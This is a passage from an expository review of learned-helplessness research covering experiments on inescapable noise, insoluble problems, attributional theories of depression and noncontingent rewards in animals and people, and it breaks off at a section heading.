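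Some players earned a penny for each success, while others could lose a £3 bonus if they failed a randomly chosen round. The threat of loss made the game more stressful but gave no more protection. This counts slightly against the idea that people need to master something unpleasant to be protected, although everyone in the study was already expecting an unpleasant task.

### Telling people that they cope well

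If earlier success protects people by convincing them that they can cope, convincing them directly might also protect them. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, tried this with healthy adults aged 19 to 30 in Mainz, Germany. They gave 40 people invented feedback saying that, according to their questionnaires, they were better at handling negative events than about 90 per cent of a comparison group. These participants then described three difficult situations they had handled well and the strengths that had helped them. Another 40 received a neutral summary of their questionnaires and described everyday routines such as getting ready for work.

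Both groups then went through 45 rounds of electric shocks and bursts of noise. The researchers said that pressing the correct key would end each round early, but for these 80 people the keys did nothing.

The flattery had no detectable effect. Participants gave almost the same answers before and after it when asked how well they would cope with future stress. During the shocks, those told they were excellent copers rated their control at 2.2 out of 7, not significantly different from the neutral group's 2.7. The two groups also did not differ significantly in helplessness, low mood, anxiety or negative feelings. A further 50 people whose keys really worked did report less helplessness, so the ratings were able to detect an effect of control.

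This experiment is weak evidence about whether believing in one's own ability protects people, because the researchers never managed to strengthen that belief. It is better evidence that the belief is hard to strengthen with a few sentences of praise, though the researchers measured it with a single five-point question, and so many people gave the same answer that there was little variation to detect. With 40 people in each group, the experiment also had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about twice as large as those in the wheel study.

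Meier and colleagues suggest that their session was too short. Programmes that raised self-efficacy in patients with heart disease or addiction usually involved several meetings with a health worker, and those lasting one to three months worked best. Brief exercises in recalling past successes have had mixed results. One reduced distress in torture survivors, while another left healthy people with more intrusive memories. Some participants felt in control even though their keys did nothing, but the flattery did not produce that feeling.

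The wheel game and the praise differ in too many ways to compare directly. Still, the players could see the wheel stop when they pressed the key, while the participants in Mainz had only a stranger's assessment, which the shocks soon gave them reason to doubt.

### How long protection lasts

Immunisation has lasted at least a week in adult rats, and 56 days in rats followed from adolescence into adulthood. In people, Fielder and colleagues tested it only within a single session, which took players about 40 minutes on average. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

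The standard experiments cannot show whether earlier success protects against a permanent loss of control, because control always returns in them. Researchers put the dog back in a box where jumping works and count it as protected if it jumps, so the test rewards persistence. If nothing the dog did ever worked again, persisting would be wasted effort, and neither the original theory nor its replacement predicts how long an immunised animal would keep trying.

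One older study did take control away without restoring it. Maier and Seligman recount how Stroebel (1969) taught rhesus monkeys to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and also controlled loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. He then moved the lever out of reach but left it in view. The monkeys received no further noise, shocks or other physical stressors, so they no longer needed the lever. They reacted frantically at first, and their body rhythms became disturbed. Later they grew weak and listless and let their fur become matted. Three compulsively pulled out their hair, and two spent hours catching imaginary insects.

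Their earlier success did not keep these monkeys well. Their decline is hard to explain if only unpleasant events cause helplessness, unless losing the lever was itself unpleasant enough to cause it. Finding out whether earlier control softened the loss or made it worse would require a comparison with monkeys that had never had a lever.

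## People given problems they could not solve

In the early 1970s, psychologists began looking for learned helplessness in students, who could say afterwards what they had expected and why they thought they had failed. Thornton and Jacobs published the first such experiment in 1971, but they told the participants without control that nothing they did would affect the shocks. Those participants might have stopped trying because of what they were told, not because of the shocks. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, avoided this problem by telling everyone who heard unpleasant noise that there was a way to stop it, although this was untrue for half of them.

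### Noise and a sliding knob

Hiroto divided 96 psychology students at the University of Portland into three groups. Two groups listened through headphones to 30 bursts of a high-pitched tone at 110 decibels, with a red button in front of them. Pressing the button stopped the tone for one group but did nothing for the other, who heard each tone for five seconds. The third group skipped this stage.

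All the students then moved to another table, where they could slide a knob along the lid of a long box, a hand-sized version of the dogs' shuttle box. A red light came on for five seconds, followed by up to five seconds of the tone. Sliding the knob to the correct end switched off the light or the tone, and the correct end changed from one trial to the next.

Students who had been unable to stop the earlier noise failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials. Those who had been able to stop the noise failed on 13 per cent, and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11 per cent. About a third of the students who had been unable to stop the noise never met Hiroto's standard for learning the task, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

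The students without control also heard far more noise, 150 seconds over 30 tones. The students with a working button cut each tone to 1.4 seconds on average, or about 42 seconds in all. Hiroto replied that both groups found the tone about equally unpleasant, at roughly 3.6 on a seven-point scale. But people can rate a noise the same after hearing very different amounts of it. *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, a later thesis, found that the harm to performance varied with the intensity of the sounds. Intensity should make no difference if lack of control is the whole cause.

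### Beliefs about control when the control is real

Hiroto chose only students with clearly internal or external scores on a locus-of-control questionnaire. Before the knob task, he told half of them that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that he would be controlling the solution and they could only guess. The box worked the same way for everyone, so this part of the experiment varied perceived control while holding actual control constant.

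Students who thought they were guessing often moved the knob only after the tone had started. On average, they moved it during the warning light, and so avoided the tone altogether, on 3.2 of the 18 trials, compared with 6.1 for students who thought the task required skill. The difference by general belief was almost the same, with external students avoiding the tone on 3.1 trials and internal students on 6.2. Neither the description of the task nor the students' general beliefs significantly affected how often they failed to stop the tone at all.

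Hiroto's results do not support his prediction that inescapable noise would do more harm to external students than to internal ones. External students were slower whatever had happened in the first stage, and he found no significant interaction between locus of control and the earlier noise. Among the students who had heard inescapable noise, the external ones did respond more slowly on average, but a general difference in speed would produce that too. He nevertheless described an interaction in his discussion, and Maier and Seligman repeated in their 1976 review that external students became helpless more easily.

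Internal students did press the useless button more often during the inescapable noise, a median of 21 times compared with 5.5 for external students. The dogs that had once escaped shocks similarly kept pressing disconnected panels.

### From noise to word puzzles

In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) tested whether helplessness spreads to an unrelated task, since students who stop reacting to a tone may have learned only to put up with that tone. They ran four experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, each with 24 students and each pairing one of two ways of removing control with one of two later tests.

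One way was inescapable noise, now at 90 decibels. The other was a set of card problems. Each card showed two patterns, which differed in letter, colour, size and border. The experimenter claimed to have one feature in mind, such as a square border, and the student had to say which side of the card contained it. In the solvable version, "correct" and "incorrect" were honest answers, and students could work out the feature within ten cards. In the insoluble version, the experimenter read the answers from a fixed list on which half were "correct". Whichever side a student chose, the chance of being right was therefore the same:

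$$\Delta P = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{left}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{right}) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

After every ten cards, the student named the feature and the experimenter said it was wrong.

The later test was either the sliding knob or a series of 20 anagrams. The letters of every anagram were scrambled in the same order. For example, ULATF gives "fault" and ERLKC gives "clerk". Anyone who noticed the pattern could solve the rest almost at once.

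Inescapable noise made students worse at both stopping noise with the knob and solving anagrams. Insoluble card problems also made students worse at stopping noise with the knob. The fourth combination, card problems followed by anagrams, produced no significant difference. Hiroto and Seligman repeated this combination with 24 more students and four insoluble problems instead of three, and found a significant difference.

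The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each comparison involved only eight students per group, and the statistical tests for harm checked for a difference only in the predicted direction, which makes a significant result easier to get. Repeating a failed experiment with a stronger treatment also makes a positive result by chance more likely. But learned inactivity does not easily explain why the effect spread from one task to another, because a habit of sitting still would not make it harder to unscramble a word.

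Hiroto and Seligman also corrected the imbalance in noise by matching students in threes, so that each trio heard identical tones. They did not match success on the card problems. Students with solvable problems were right more often and found every rule, while the others got every rule wrong. The card experiments therefore combined lack of control with failure. The noise experiments did too, though less obviously, because a red light came on whenever a tone ended by itself, and the instructions explained that this meant the student had not stopped it.

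The third member of each trio in the noise experiments heard the same tones but was told only to listen. These students had no more control than those with the useless button, yet they later performed about as well as those who had been able to stop the noise. Uncontrollable noise impaired later performance only when students had tried to stop it and failed.

This result is hard to explain by applying the revised animal theory directly to people, because the students who merely listened never learned that they had control and so should have become passive too. A moderately annoying tone may be too mild to set off the reaction that shocks cause in rats. If so, the students' trouble with knobs and anagrams had a different cause from the rats' failure to escape.

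### Trying, noticing and mood

The original theory predicts that people without control will try less. Hiroto's students fit that prediction, but when Hiroto and Seligman asked students how hard they had tried, the groups gave similar answers for both stages. Either the students judged their own effort poorly, or some of them tried as hard as before and still did badly. Students did rate inescapable noise and insoluble problems as about twice as frustrating as the controllable versions.

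Maier and Seligman describe an experiment in which Miller and Seligman gave students anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order, and counted how many each student solved in a row before noticing the pattern. Students who were not depressed needed about seven anagrams after inescapable noise, compared with 4.5 after noise they could stop and 3.7 after no noise. Those who had heard inescapable noise could solve the anagrams, but they were slower to see why their solutions worked.

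Depressed students who had heard no noise also needed about seven anagrams. Similarities like this led Seligman to propose learned helplessness as a model of depression, though two groups can have the same difficulty for different reasons. Oddly, the depressed students needed slightly fewer anagrams after inescapable noise than after none.

In *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, Tuffin, Hesketh and Podd (1985) gave people a thinking task with feedback unrelated to their answers. As predicted, this worsened their mood, raising anxiety, depression and hostility. The rise in hostility is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had simply given up.

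### Students who tried harder

Some students responded to lack of control by trying harder. In *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control* (Roth and Bootzin, 1974), undergraduates who received random feedback on concept problems made more attempts to control the next unpleasant thing they faced than students who had not received it. Roth and Bootzin had expected them to be passive. With 28 participants, the result could be chance, but other experimenters also found improved performance after uncontrollable events.

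The social psychologist Jack Brehm had already proposed an explanation for behaviour of this kind in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). In Brehm's theory, people regard certain actions as theirs to take, and the threat or loss of one of these freedoms motivates them to get it back. He called this state reactance. People in it may want the forbidden option more than before, become angry with whoever removed it, or defy the restriction. Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more, and it occurs only if the person had the freedom or believed they did.

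Reactance theory predicts that people who lose control will try harder to regain it, while helplessness theory predicts that they will give up. Wortman and Brehm (1975) proposed that people do both in sequence. In their model, people resist as long as they expect to have control and become helpless once repeated failure convinces them that they have none. For example, someone whose key sticks in their own front door turns it harder, because the key has always worked, and gives up after half an hour of failure. They wouldn't struggle with a stranger's locked door, because they don't expect their key to open it.

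Both stages are stronger when the outcome matters more. A parent whose small child is behind the door will struggle harder than someone who left an umbrella there, and will be more distressed and passive if they conclude that nothing works. People who never expected control should skip the struggle and become helpless sooner.

Roth and Kubal (1975) tested the model in *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance*. They gave 63 undergraduates concept problems with feedback unrelated to their answers, and varied the number of problems and how important the task seemed. They found both helplessness and improved performance. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, add that the students thought they had signed up for two separate experiments on the same day in the same building. Those who failed a task described as an excellent predictor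 of college grades did badly in the second experiment, while those told that the first was just an experiment on learning did better.

The separation answers an objection to Hiroto and Seligman's results. Their students knew that both tasks belonged to one study, so after one impossible puzzle they had good reason to suspect the next. Roth and Kubal's students had less reason to suspect it, and some still did worse. But telling students that a test predicts their grades not only makes it more important, it also suggests that a student who fails lacks an ability needed in every other course. Abramson and colleagues used this implication to explain the result without reactance. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a task with high stakes and no wider implications, such as a peculiar game with a large cash prize.

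A model in which failure can either increase or reduce effort can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. To make a real prediction from it, an experimenter has to say beforehand when people will stop expecting control, or ask them during the task whether they still expect it. Roth and Kubal partly met this requirement by fixing the amount of failure in advance.

### Coming to approve of a restriction

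The model leaves out rationalization, in which people view a restriction more favourably because they cannot avoid it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told people about restrictions such as lower speed limits in cities. When the restriction was certain to come into force, people viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did and valued the lost freedom less. When there was a small chance that it would not come into force, they viewed it less favourably and valued the freedom more.

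This supports Wortman and Brehm's idea that resistance depends on hope. However, the people without hope not only gave up but also persuaded themselves that the loss was acceptable. This is a form of secondary control, because they adjusted themselves to circumstances instead of changing them. The experiments measured opinions about policies, and nobody had to live with the results. A speed limit is also easy to approve of because it saves lives. People might find it much harder to rationalise a loss that nobody can give them a good reason for.

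### Why people think they failed

Hiroto and Seligman asked their students whether they had been unable to solve the problem and whether the problem was unsolvable. On a seven-point scale, students without control rated both possibilities between 4.3 and 4.9. They thought that they might be incompetent and also that the task might be impossible.

Abramson and colleagues distinguished personal helplessness, in which people believe that others could control the outcome but that they cannot, from universal helplessness, in which they believe that nobody could. They argued that this distinction is crucial and that the original theory had no way to express it. In both cases, ΔP is zero for everything the person can do.

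The reformulated theory describes how lack of control leads to helplessness in people:

1. Nothing the person does affects the outcome.
2. The person notices this.
3. They decide on a cause.
4. The cause leads them to expect that their future actions will or will not matter.
5. If they expect their actions not to matter, they become helpless.

The students who only listened to the noise fit this account. Nobody had asked them to stop it, so they had no chance to discover that they couldn't.

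Abramson and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of helplessness with a father whose child has leukaemia and a student who fails at school. The father spends everything he has on treatment, but the child does not improve, and he concludes that the disease is incurable. The student works constantly and hires tutors, but still fails and concludes that he is stupid. The theory predicts the following:

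| | Father | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that he can change the outcome | No | No |
| Believes that others like him could | No | Yes |
| Kind of helplessness | Universal | Personal |
| Stops trying | Yes | Yes |
| Is slow to notice if his actions begin to work | Yes | Yes |
| Loses self-esteem | No | Yes |

(Most children with leukaemia now survive, so the example has aged. A father who had given up on the old evidence might be slow to believe in a treatment that worked.)

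Self-esteem depends on how people compare themselves with similar people, not with everyone. A struggling graduate student in mathematics gets no comfort from knowing that most people cannot do topology, because her fellow students can. A schoolchild is not ashamed of failing a problem that only professional mathematicians can solve.

Abramson and colleagues argue that low mood comes from expecting something bad to happen, while passivity and slow learning come from expecting to have no influence over it. They therefore attribute the father's sadness to the bad outcome he expects rather than to lack of control as such. The student expects a bad outcome too, so on their theory both men should be sad, but only the student should think less of himself.

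The two cases also call for different remedies. Training might help the student, but teaching the father to be a better parent would not help his child.

This distinction also undermines Hiroto's conclusion that inescapable noise, an external locus of control and a belief in chance all reflect a single expectation. In the reformulated theory, the failing student is helpless but explains his failure internally, by blaming himself. People can be helpless whether their explanation is internal or external, so sorting them into those two groups with a questionnaire does not identify who is helpless.

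### How far helplessness spreads and how long it lasts

The original theory could not predict whether failing at one thing would make a person give up on everything. Abramson and colleagues proposed that this depends on two further features of the failure's cause. The cause can be stable, meaning it will still be present later, or unstable, meaning it may not be. It can also be global, affecting many parts of life, or specific, affecting only one.

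Suppose a student does badly on the mathematics part of an entrance exam, has to sit the verbal part in an hour, and will retake the mathematics in a few months. With eight kinds of explanation, based on the examples that Abramson and colleagues give, the predictions are these:

| Cause | Internal example | External example | Helpless on the verbal test | Helpless on the retake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
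| Stable, global | I'm not intelligent | This exam board sets unfair tests | Yes | Yes |
| Unstable, global | I'm exhausted | It's an unlucky day | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Stable, specific | I have no ability in mathematics | This exam board sets unfair mathematics tests | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Unstable, specific | I'm fed up with mathematics problems | I was unlucky on that mathematics test | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

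Only the explanations in the internal column should lower self-esteem. A student who blames an unfair exam board may therefore keep her self-esteem and still give up on every test the board sets. Whether she keeps trying depends on how lasting and widespread she thinks the cause is.

The predictions apply to expectations, which new evidence can change. If the student learns that everyone did badly and that the exam board has new management, she may expect to do well in the retake despite how she first explained her result. Abramson and colleagues also suspected that people lose more self-esteem and feel worse when they are more certain of being helpless and the outcome matters more to them.

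Abramson and colleagues used the same scheme to explain why experimenters can send participants home without lasting harm. Telling a student that nobody could have solved the problem makes the helplessness universal, which should restore self-esteem. By itself, this should not restore effort, since a person who thinks everything is impossible for everyone has no reason to try. They suggest that the explanation also works because it is narrow. The student blames the failure on psychologists' unfair puzzles and so has no reason to expect failure elsewhere.

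### Testing the two kinds of helplessness

The central prediction is that personal and universal helplessness should harm performance equally, but only personal helplessness should lower self-esteem. Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman tested the prediction about performance in 1976 by giving students insoluble card problems and leading them towards an internal or an external explanation. Abramson and colleagues report that both groups did worse on anagrams than students given solvable problems or none. A 1977 study by Abramson found that both kinds of helplessness harmed performance but only the personal kind lowered self-esteem.

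Other results fit the theory less clearly. Wortman and colleagues (1976) and Hanusa and Schulz (1977) told some people that they were personally helpless on a task and others that anyone would be. Neither group did worse on the next task. This appears to contradict the theory, but the later task may have been too easy to reveal any harm, because people who had no control and received no explanation did not do worse either. In Wortman's study, people told they were personally helpless were more distressed than those told anyone would be, as the theory predicts.

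Tennen and Eller (1977) tried to influence explanations more subtly. They gave students a series of insoluble problems and told them the problems were getting either easier or harder. Students are likely to blame a lack of ability when they fail a problem they think is easy, but can blame the problem if they think it is hard. In what the students believed was an unrelated second experiment, those told the problems were getting easier did badly on anagrams, and those told they were getting harder did better than normal. The difference between the groups fits the theory, but the theory does not predict that the second group would do better than normal. Abramson and colleagues suggested that people may make up for lost control once they leave the situation in which they lost it, and admitted that nobody understood the effect well.

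The experiment also changed two things at once. A lack of ability is internal and global, while the difficulty of one set of problems is external and specific. The difference in performance could therefore come from how widely the students thought the cause applied, which is how Abramson and colleagues interpreted it. They acknowledged that earlier studies repeatedly confused the two features. They also built the theory partly to explain these older results, so the results are a weaker test of it than new predictions would be.

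After people had failed, Teasdale (1978) either let them succeed at something or had them recall similar past successes. Both methods made people more likely to blame the failure on external causes, but only actual success improved their performance. Praise also failed to help people in Mainz, so in both cases talking about competence was a poor substitute for using it. Klein and Seligman had similarly found that solving a few problems was enough to restore normal performance in students who had heard inescapable noise.

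Blaming oneself is also not always harmful. In studies by Carol Dweck and colleagues, girls in their fourth year of school tended to attribute failure to a lack of ability and did badly on the next test. Boys of the same age blamed a lack of effort or their own bad behaviour, and did well. Both groups blamed themselves, but a child can decide to try harder. Children who learned to attribute failure in mathematics to a lack of effort also performed better than those who attributed it to ability. Learning this would not help someone whose effort makes no difference, like the students with insoluble cards.

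### Explanatory style and hopelessness

After 1978, researchers mostly stopped giving people insoluble problems and began measuring how they habitually explain bad events. Maier and colleagues describe the main questionnaire, which presents imaginary events and asks respondents to give a cause for each and rate that cause as internal or external, stable or unstable, and global or specific. People who usually choose internal, stable and global causes have what Seligman called a pessimistic explanatory style. According to the theory, this style makes them more vulnerable to depression when something bad actually happens.

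Maier and colleagues report that several hundred studies have related explanatory style to depression, far more than the number of experiments with noise and anagrams. Pessimism and depression could be correlated because pessimism causes depression, because depression makes people pessimistic, or because people with harder lives have reason to be both pessimistic and depressed. Cognitive therapy trains depressed people to question their own interpretations, and their explanations become more optimistic as their symptoms improve. This shows that explanations and symptoms change together, but not which changes first.

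Although the research had begun with the question of control, the questionnaire also did not ask whether respondents thought they could control the events. In the laboratory, experimenters had always determined whether events were controllable, but outside it people disagree about what they can control. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that apparently pessimistic explanations can be beneficial when people think a bad event is controllable, perhaps because they then believe that things could be different. They also warn against telling people in terrible conditions to be more optimistic, since explanatory style partly reflects the lives people have. And they question whether the division between oneself and others has the same meaning in collectivist cultures as in the United States.

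Abramson, Metalsky and Alloy revised the theory again in 1989, giving more weight to how important events are. As Maier and colleagues point out, traffic lights and pollen counts are unpleasant and beyond anyone's control, yet they hardly ever make people depressed. The revised theory, called the hopelessness theory, concerns one kind of depression. People become hopeless when they expect that something they badly want will not happen, or that something they dread will, and that nothing they do can change this. Lack of control is only part of this definition, so someone who controls nothing but confidently expects good things is not hopeless, although they might still lose the habit of trying.

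## Food and rewards that arrive whatever the recipient does

The original theory of learned helplessness predicts that animals given free food will be slower to learn to work for it. The revised theory, which is about unpleasant events, makes no such prediction. Experiments on noncontingent reward, a good outcome that arrives whatever the recipient does, can therefore help decide between the two theories.

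If animals given free rewards do worse than animals that earned the same rewards, either the free rewards did harm or earning rewards helped. Researchers need a third group that had neither experience to tell which.

### Learned laziness in pigeons

Engberg, Hansen and colleagues (1972), in *Acquisition of Key-Pecking via Autoshaping as a Function of Prior Experience*, trained one group of pigeons to press a treadle for food. A second group received food whatever they did, and a third had only a little practice at eating from the food hopper. The researchers then gave all the pigeons a disk (a key) that lit up from time to time just before food arrived. The treadle-trained pigeons started pecking the key soonest, and those that had received free food started last. Engberg and colleagues suggested that the free-food group had acquired "learned laziness", a general reluctance to work that comes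 from never having had to.

Pecking the key earned the pigeons nothing. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, had found that pigeons start to peck a key if its light regularly comes before food, even though the food arrives whether they peck or not. The test therefore measured how quickly the pigeons picked up a pointless habit. The "lazy" pigeons pecked less and got as much food as the others.

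Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz (1973), in *Pitfalls Of Organismic Concepts*, raised two objections to the experiment, which Maier and Seligman set out in their 1976 review. First, pecking at a light that signals food is mostly a reaction to the signal, so it is a poor measure of an animal's willingness to work. Second, the pigeons had habits that could compete with pecking. Those given free food had probably learned to stand by the hopper, which was still there during the test. Those trained on the treadle had learned to stand at the treadle, but the researchers had removed it, so that habit no longer kept them from pecking.

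Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck later tested the second objection by leaving the treadle in place for some of the trained pigeons. Once pecking had settled to a steady rate, these pigeons pecked less than untrained ones, as expected if the objection was right. The free-food pigeons also pecked less, but pigeons trained on a treadle that had since been removed did not. Engberg's main result had been that earlier experience affected how fast pigeons started pecking, but here it had hardly any effect on that. In a further test, a peck cancelled the food that was about to arrive. The treadle-trained pigeons pecked substantially more than the rest, which may have been industriousness but lost them food.

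Welker, one of the original researchers, answered Gamzu's criticisms with a better experiment. He first trained pigeons to peck a key, then tested them on a treadle that delivered food. The key stayed in place, so the trained pigeons also had an old habit to distract them. Pigeons that had received free food still learned more slowly, and the difference grew when each meal required three presses. Waiting by the hopper could still explain part of the difference, but Gamzu's other criticisms no longer apply.

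Goodkin (1976) and Wight and Katzev (1977) found that rats without control over their food were later worse at escaping shocks. This is harder to explain by waiting in the wrong place, because there was no hopper to wait at during the shocks. But Job (1988) found that free food slowed rats down only if the lever they later had to press had been in the cage when the food arrived. Those rats may have learned that the lever was useless, rather than that effort in general was useless. Maier and Seligman cite a similar result with signals. Mellgren and Ost (1971) gave rats a signal unrelated to the arrival of food, and the rats then took longer than untrained rats to learn that the signal had started to predict food.

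This narrower kind of learning is much less worrying than laziness, because an animal that ignores one lever may still try another.

*The Positive Analogue of Learned Helplessness* (Curtis, 1980) describes an experiment in which Palese gave rats free pellets either from a hopper or through the ceiling. Both groups were later slower to learn than rats that had earned their pellets. But this experiment also had no untrained rats for comparison, so the whole difference could have come from the rats that earned their pellets becoming better learners.

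### Animals that grew up with control

*Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats* (Joffe, Rawson and Mulick, 1973) tested the effect of control throughout an upbringing, rather than for a few sessions. One group of rats grew up in cages where pressing levers delivered food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats got the same food, water and light but had no control over them. When later placed in an unfamiliar open space, the rats raised with control explored more and defecated less, which are both conventional signs of less fear.

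In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) kept 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four from their second month of life. Two "master" groups could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups received the same things regardless of what they did. The fifth group lived in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

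Testing began when the monkeys were over six months old. The masters showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys did, and explored a playroom more. When the researchers separated monkeys from their companions, masters and yoked monkeys reacted alike unless they could do something active about the situation, in which case the masters coped better.

On most measures, the yoked monkeys did no worse than those from the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues therefore attributed the differences to the benefits of control rather than to any harm from free treats. This is the natural reading, but monkeys in the standard cage also had little control over anything, so the comparison shows only that free treats were no worse than a dull cage without them. The varied treats may also have helped the young monkeys, and having no control over them may have done about as much harm.

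The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the infants lived in groups of four and could make one another bolder or more timid. The main result is therefore closer to a comparison of two groups with two others than of eight monkeys with eight others.

A later experiment, reported by Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006) in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, found similar benefits under narrower conditions. For 12 weeks, some of 12 infant monkeys could press a lever for treats, while the others got treats without having to do anything. At five months old, each infant was tested in an unfamiliar place, once alone and once in company. When tested alone, the monkeys that had controlled their treats were more active, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, reacted less. In company, the two groups did not differ significantly.

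Their resting cortisol did not differ either, so the free treats had apparently not made daily life more stressful. The infants that pressed the lever most were also the most active and had the smallest cortisol reactions. Pressing may have made them calmer, or bold infants may just press levers more.

### Working for food that is also free

Many animals choose to work for food when they could have it for free, as might be expected if earning it does them some good. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. The Refinement Database, a catalogue of research on laboratory animals, summarises a 1969 experiment by Allen Neuringer in which pigeons pecked a disk for grain while identical grain was freely available. Rats likewise pressed a lever for pellets with free pellets in front of them.

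*Free Food or Earned Food?*, a review by Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), found that animals choose earned food over free food less often when they are hungry and when the work is harder. Domestic cats are a well-known exception to the preference for earned food. Koffer and Coulson reported in *Feline Indolence* (1971) that cats preferred free food, and Delgado, Han and Bain reached the same conclusion about pet cats half a century later.

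One explanation is that producing food is rewarding in itself. Inglis and colleagues preferred another, that the animal is gathering information. A rat that keeps checking the lever will know what to do if the free supply runs out, and a well-fed rat can spare the effort to check. The explanations differ on how much an animal with a permanent free supply loses when the lever is taken away. It loses a pleasure if the work itself is rewarding, but very little if the lever matters as a source of information, though it may be unable to find out whether the supply is reliable without checking.

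Contrafreeloading also shows only a preference. The animals in Neuringer's experiment had both free food and food they had to work for, and their choice does not show that they would have suffered with free food alone. Their behavior does count against the idea that free food destroys the willingness to work. They had as much free food as they wanted and kept pecking and pressing, perhaps because doing so still had an effect.

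### People who were always right

Experimenters were slow to test the effects of noncontingent rewards on people. Lamb (1982), in *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, notes that unpleasant events had produced helplessness in species from goldfish to humans before anyone did much research with such rewards.

Rewards that come only some of the time are disappointing. An animal that expects food and finds none will try to get away. Maier and Seligman describe rats that had learned to run down an alley to a box of food and readily jumped out of the box once it was empty. If a study that rewards people at random produces helplessness, the cause might therefore be frustration at the missing rewards rather than the rewards themselves.

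Benson and Kennelly (1976) tried to remove the frustration by telling people that they were right every time. Curtis gives a detailed account of the experiment, which used card problems like those of Hiroto and Seligman. There were five problems of ten cards each, and four groups:

- One group had solvable problems and honest answers.
- The second had insoluble problems with random answers, and its final guess was always "incorrect".
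- The third had insoluble problems too, but every answer and every final guess was "correct".
- The fourth went straight to the test, 20 anagrams of the kind Hiroto and Seligman used.

The group with solvable problems noticed the pattern in the anagrams soonest, and the group that always ended up wrong noticed it last. The group that was always right came in between and did no worse than people who had skipped the cards. The always-right and always-wrong groups rated the card problems equally uncontrollable, so the always-right group had noticed its lack of control without detectable harm. Benson and Kennelly concluded that helplessness requires something unpleasant.

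As with the infant monkeys, control improved people's later performance, while success that came regardless of what they did had no effect on it.

But the groups differed on only one of the three measures of performance. On the other two, speed and the number of anagrams left unsolved, the people who had skipped the cards did worst, though not significantly. Curtis also doubts that being told "correct" every time is pleasant for someone trying to solve a puzzle by elimination, because it makes the puzzle impossible to solve and may make the person suspicious or annoyed. Annoyance might make some people try harder and others try less, which would leave the average unchanged.

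Other experimenters did find that noncontingent success impaired later performance. Griffith (1977) gave two groups the same random mixture of "correct" and "incorrect" as they worked on problems, then told one group that its final solutions were right and the other that they were wrong. Both groups later did worse on anagrams than people who had been given solvable problems. Tiggemann (1981), in *Noncontingent Success versus Noncontingent Failure and Learned Helplessness*, used a neutral buzzer with 40 psychology students and found that both noncontingent success and failure made them slower to escape the buzzer later and more likely to fail. Her study had no untreated group, however, so it shows only that they did worse than students whose failures had depended on what they did.

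Koller and Kaplan (1978) found that success did less damage than failure when neither depended on what people did. They suggested that people who have failed with every idea have none left to try on the next problem, which doesn't happen to people who have succeeded. The damage disappeared when Koller and Kaplan told participants before the test that their actions had not affected the earlier outcomes.

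### Rewards that carry false information

In the most telling experiments, people could not detect the deception. Gampel (1976), whose dissertation Curtis describes, studied 160 college students. The first task was to make out words against background noise, which he set for each student so that they could not tell whether they had heard correctly. He told some students they were right every time and others they were wrong every time. The rest got honest feedback or skipped the task. All of them then had to learn a rule for sorting things. The students always told they were right and those always told they were wrong both gave fewer correct answers than every other group, including the one that had skipped the first task.

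Gampel's result directly contradicts Benson and Kennelly. The students always succeeded and had no visible reason for suspicion, but they did worse than an untreated group.

In Curtis's own experiment, students aimed a light gun at a target. The beam was invisible, so their only feedback was a tone. For half the students the tone was a reward that meant a hit, and for the other half it was a punishment that meant a miss. Within each half, some students heard tones that depended on their aim. Each of the others was yoked to one of these students and received that person's hits and misses, wherever they pointed the gun.

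Yoked students in both conditions then did worse at anagrams than students who had not done any shooting, and by about the same amount. Students with honest feedback did no better than those who had not done any shooting. Frustration at missing cannot easily explain the yoked students' lower scores, because their partners with honest feedback had missed exactly as often.

The yoked students did not know that their aim made no difference. They felt no more helpless than their partners, and the two groups did not differ in anxiety, depression or hostility. This fits poorly with the reformulated theory, in which people have to notice their lack of control before it can harm them. It also bears on whether believing you have control can substitute for having it, because these students thought they were shooting at a target in the ordinary way, and that belief did not protect their later performance.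 However, a questionnaire at the end of a session can miss suspicions that people had earlier in the session.

Praise can also lose its effect when it arrives whatever the child does. Eisenberger, Kaplan and Singer (1974) said "good" to children at random moments, and the children later learned less well on a task in which "good" was the feedback. The effect disappeared when the experimenters explained that "good" now meant a correct answer. In a similar experiment by Babad (1972) with children in their third year of school, it disappeared when a different adult gave the praise. The children had apparently learned, correctly, that the first adult's "good" meant nothing, rather than becoming helpless or lazy.

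The human experiments are therefore a poor model of free food. "Correct", "good" and the sound of a hit are rewards, but they are also information about how well someone is doing, so experimenters who give them at random are giving false information. A person who gets lunch every day regardless of effort has not been misled, so it would not be surprising if false feedback harmed learning and free lunches did not.

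Experiments with material rewards come somewhat closer. Lamb and three colleagues (1987) used praise and poker chips that people could exchange for items such as food or cinema tickets. Rewards unrelated to behaviour impaired performance even in what participants took to be a separate experiment. Most studies of helplessness have not passed a test this strict. Results with other rewards unrelated to behaviour depended on who took part. Jardine and Winefield (1981) found that university students could do better afterwards, depending on their motivation to achieve, but in two experiments with school pupils, the pupils did worse.

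### Which harms extend to good outcomes

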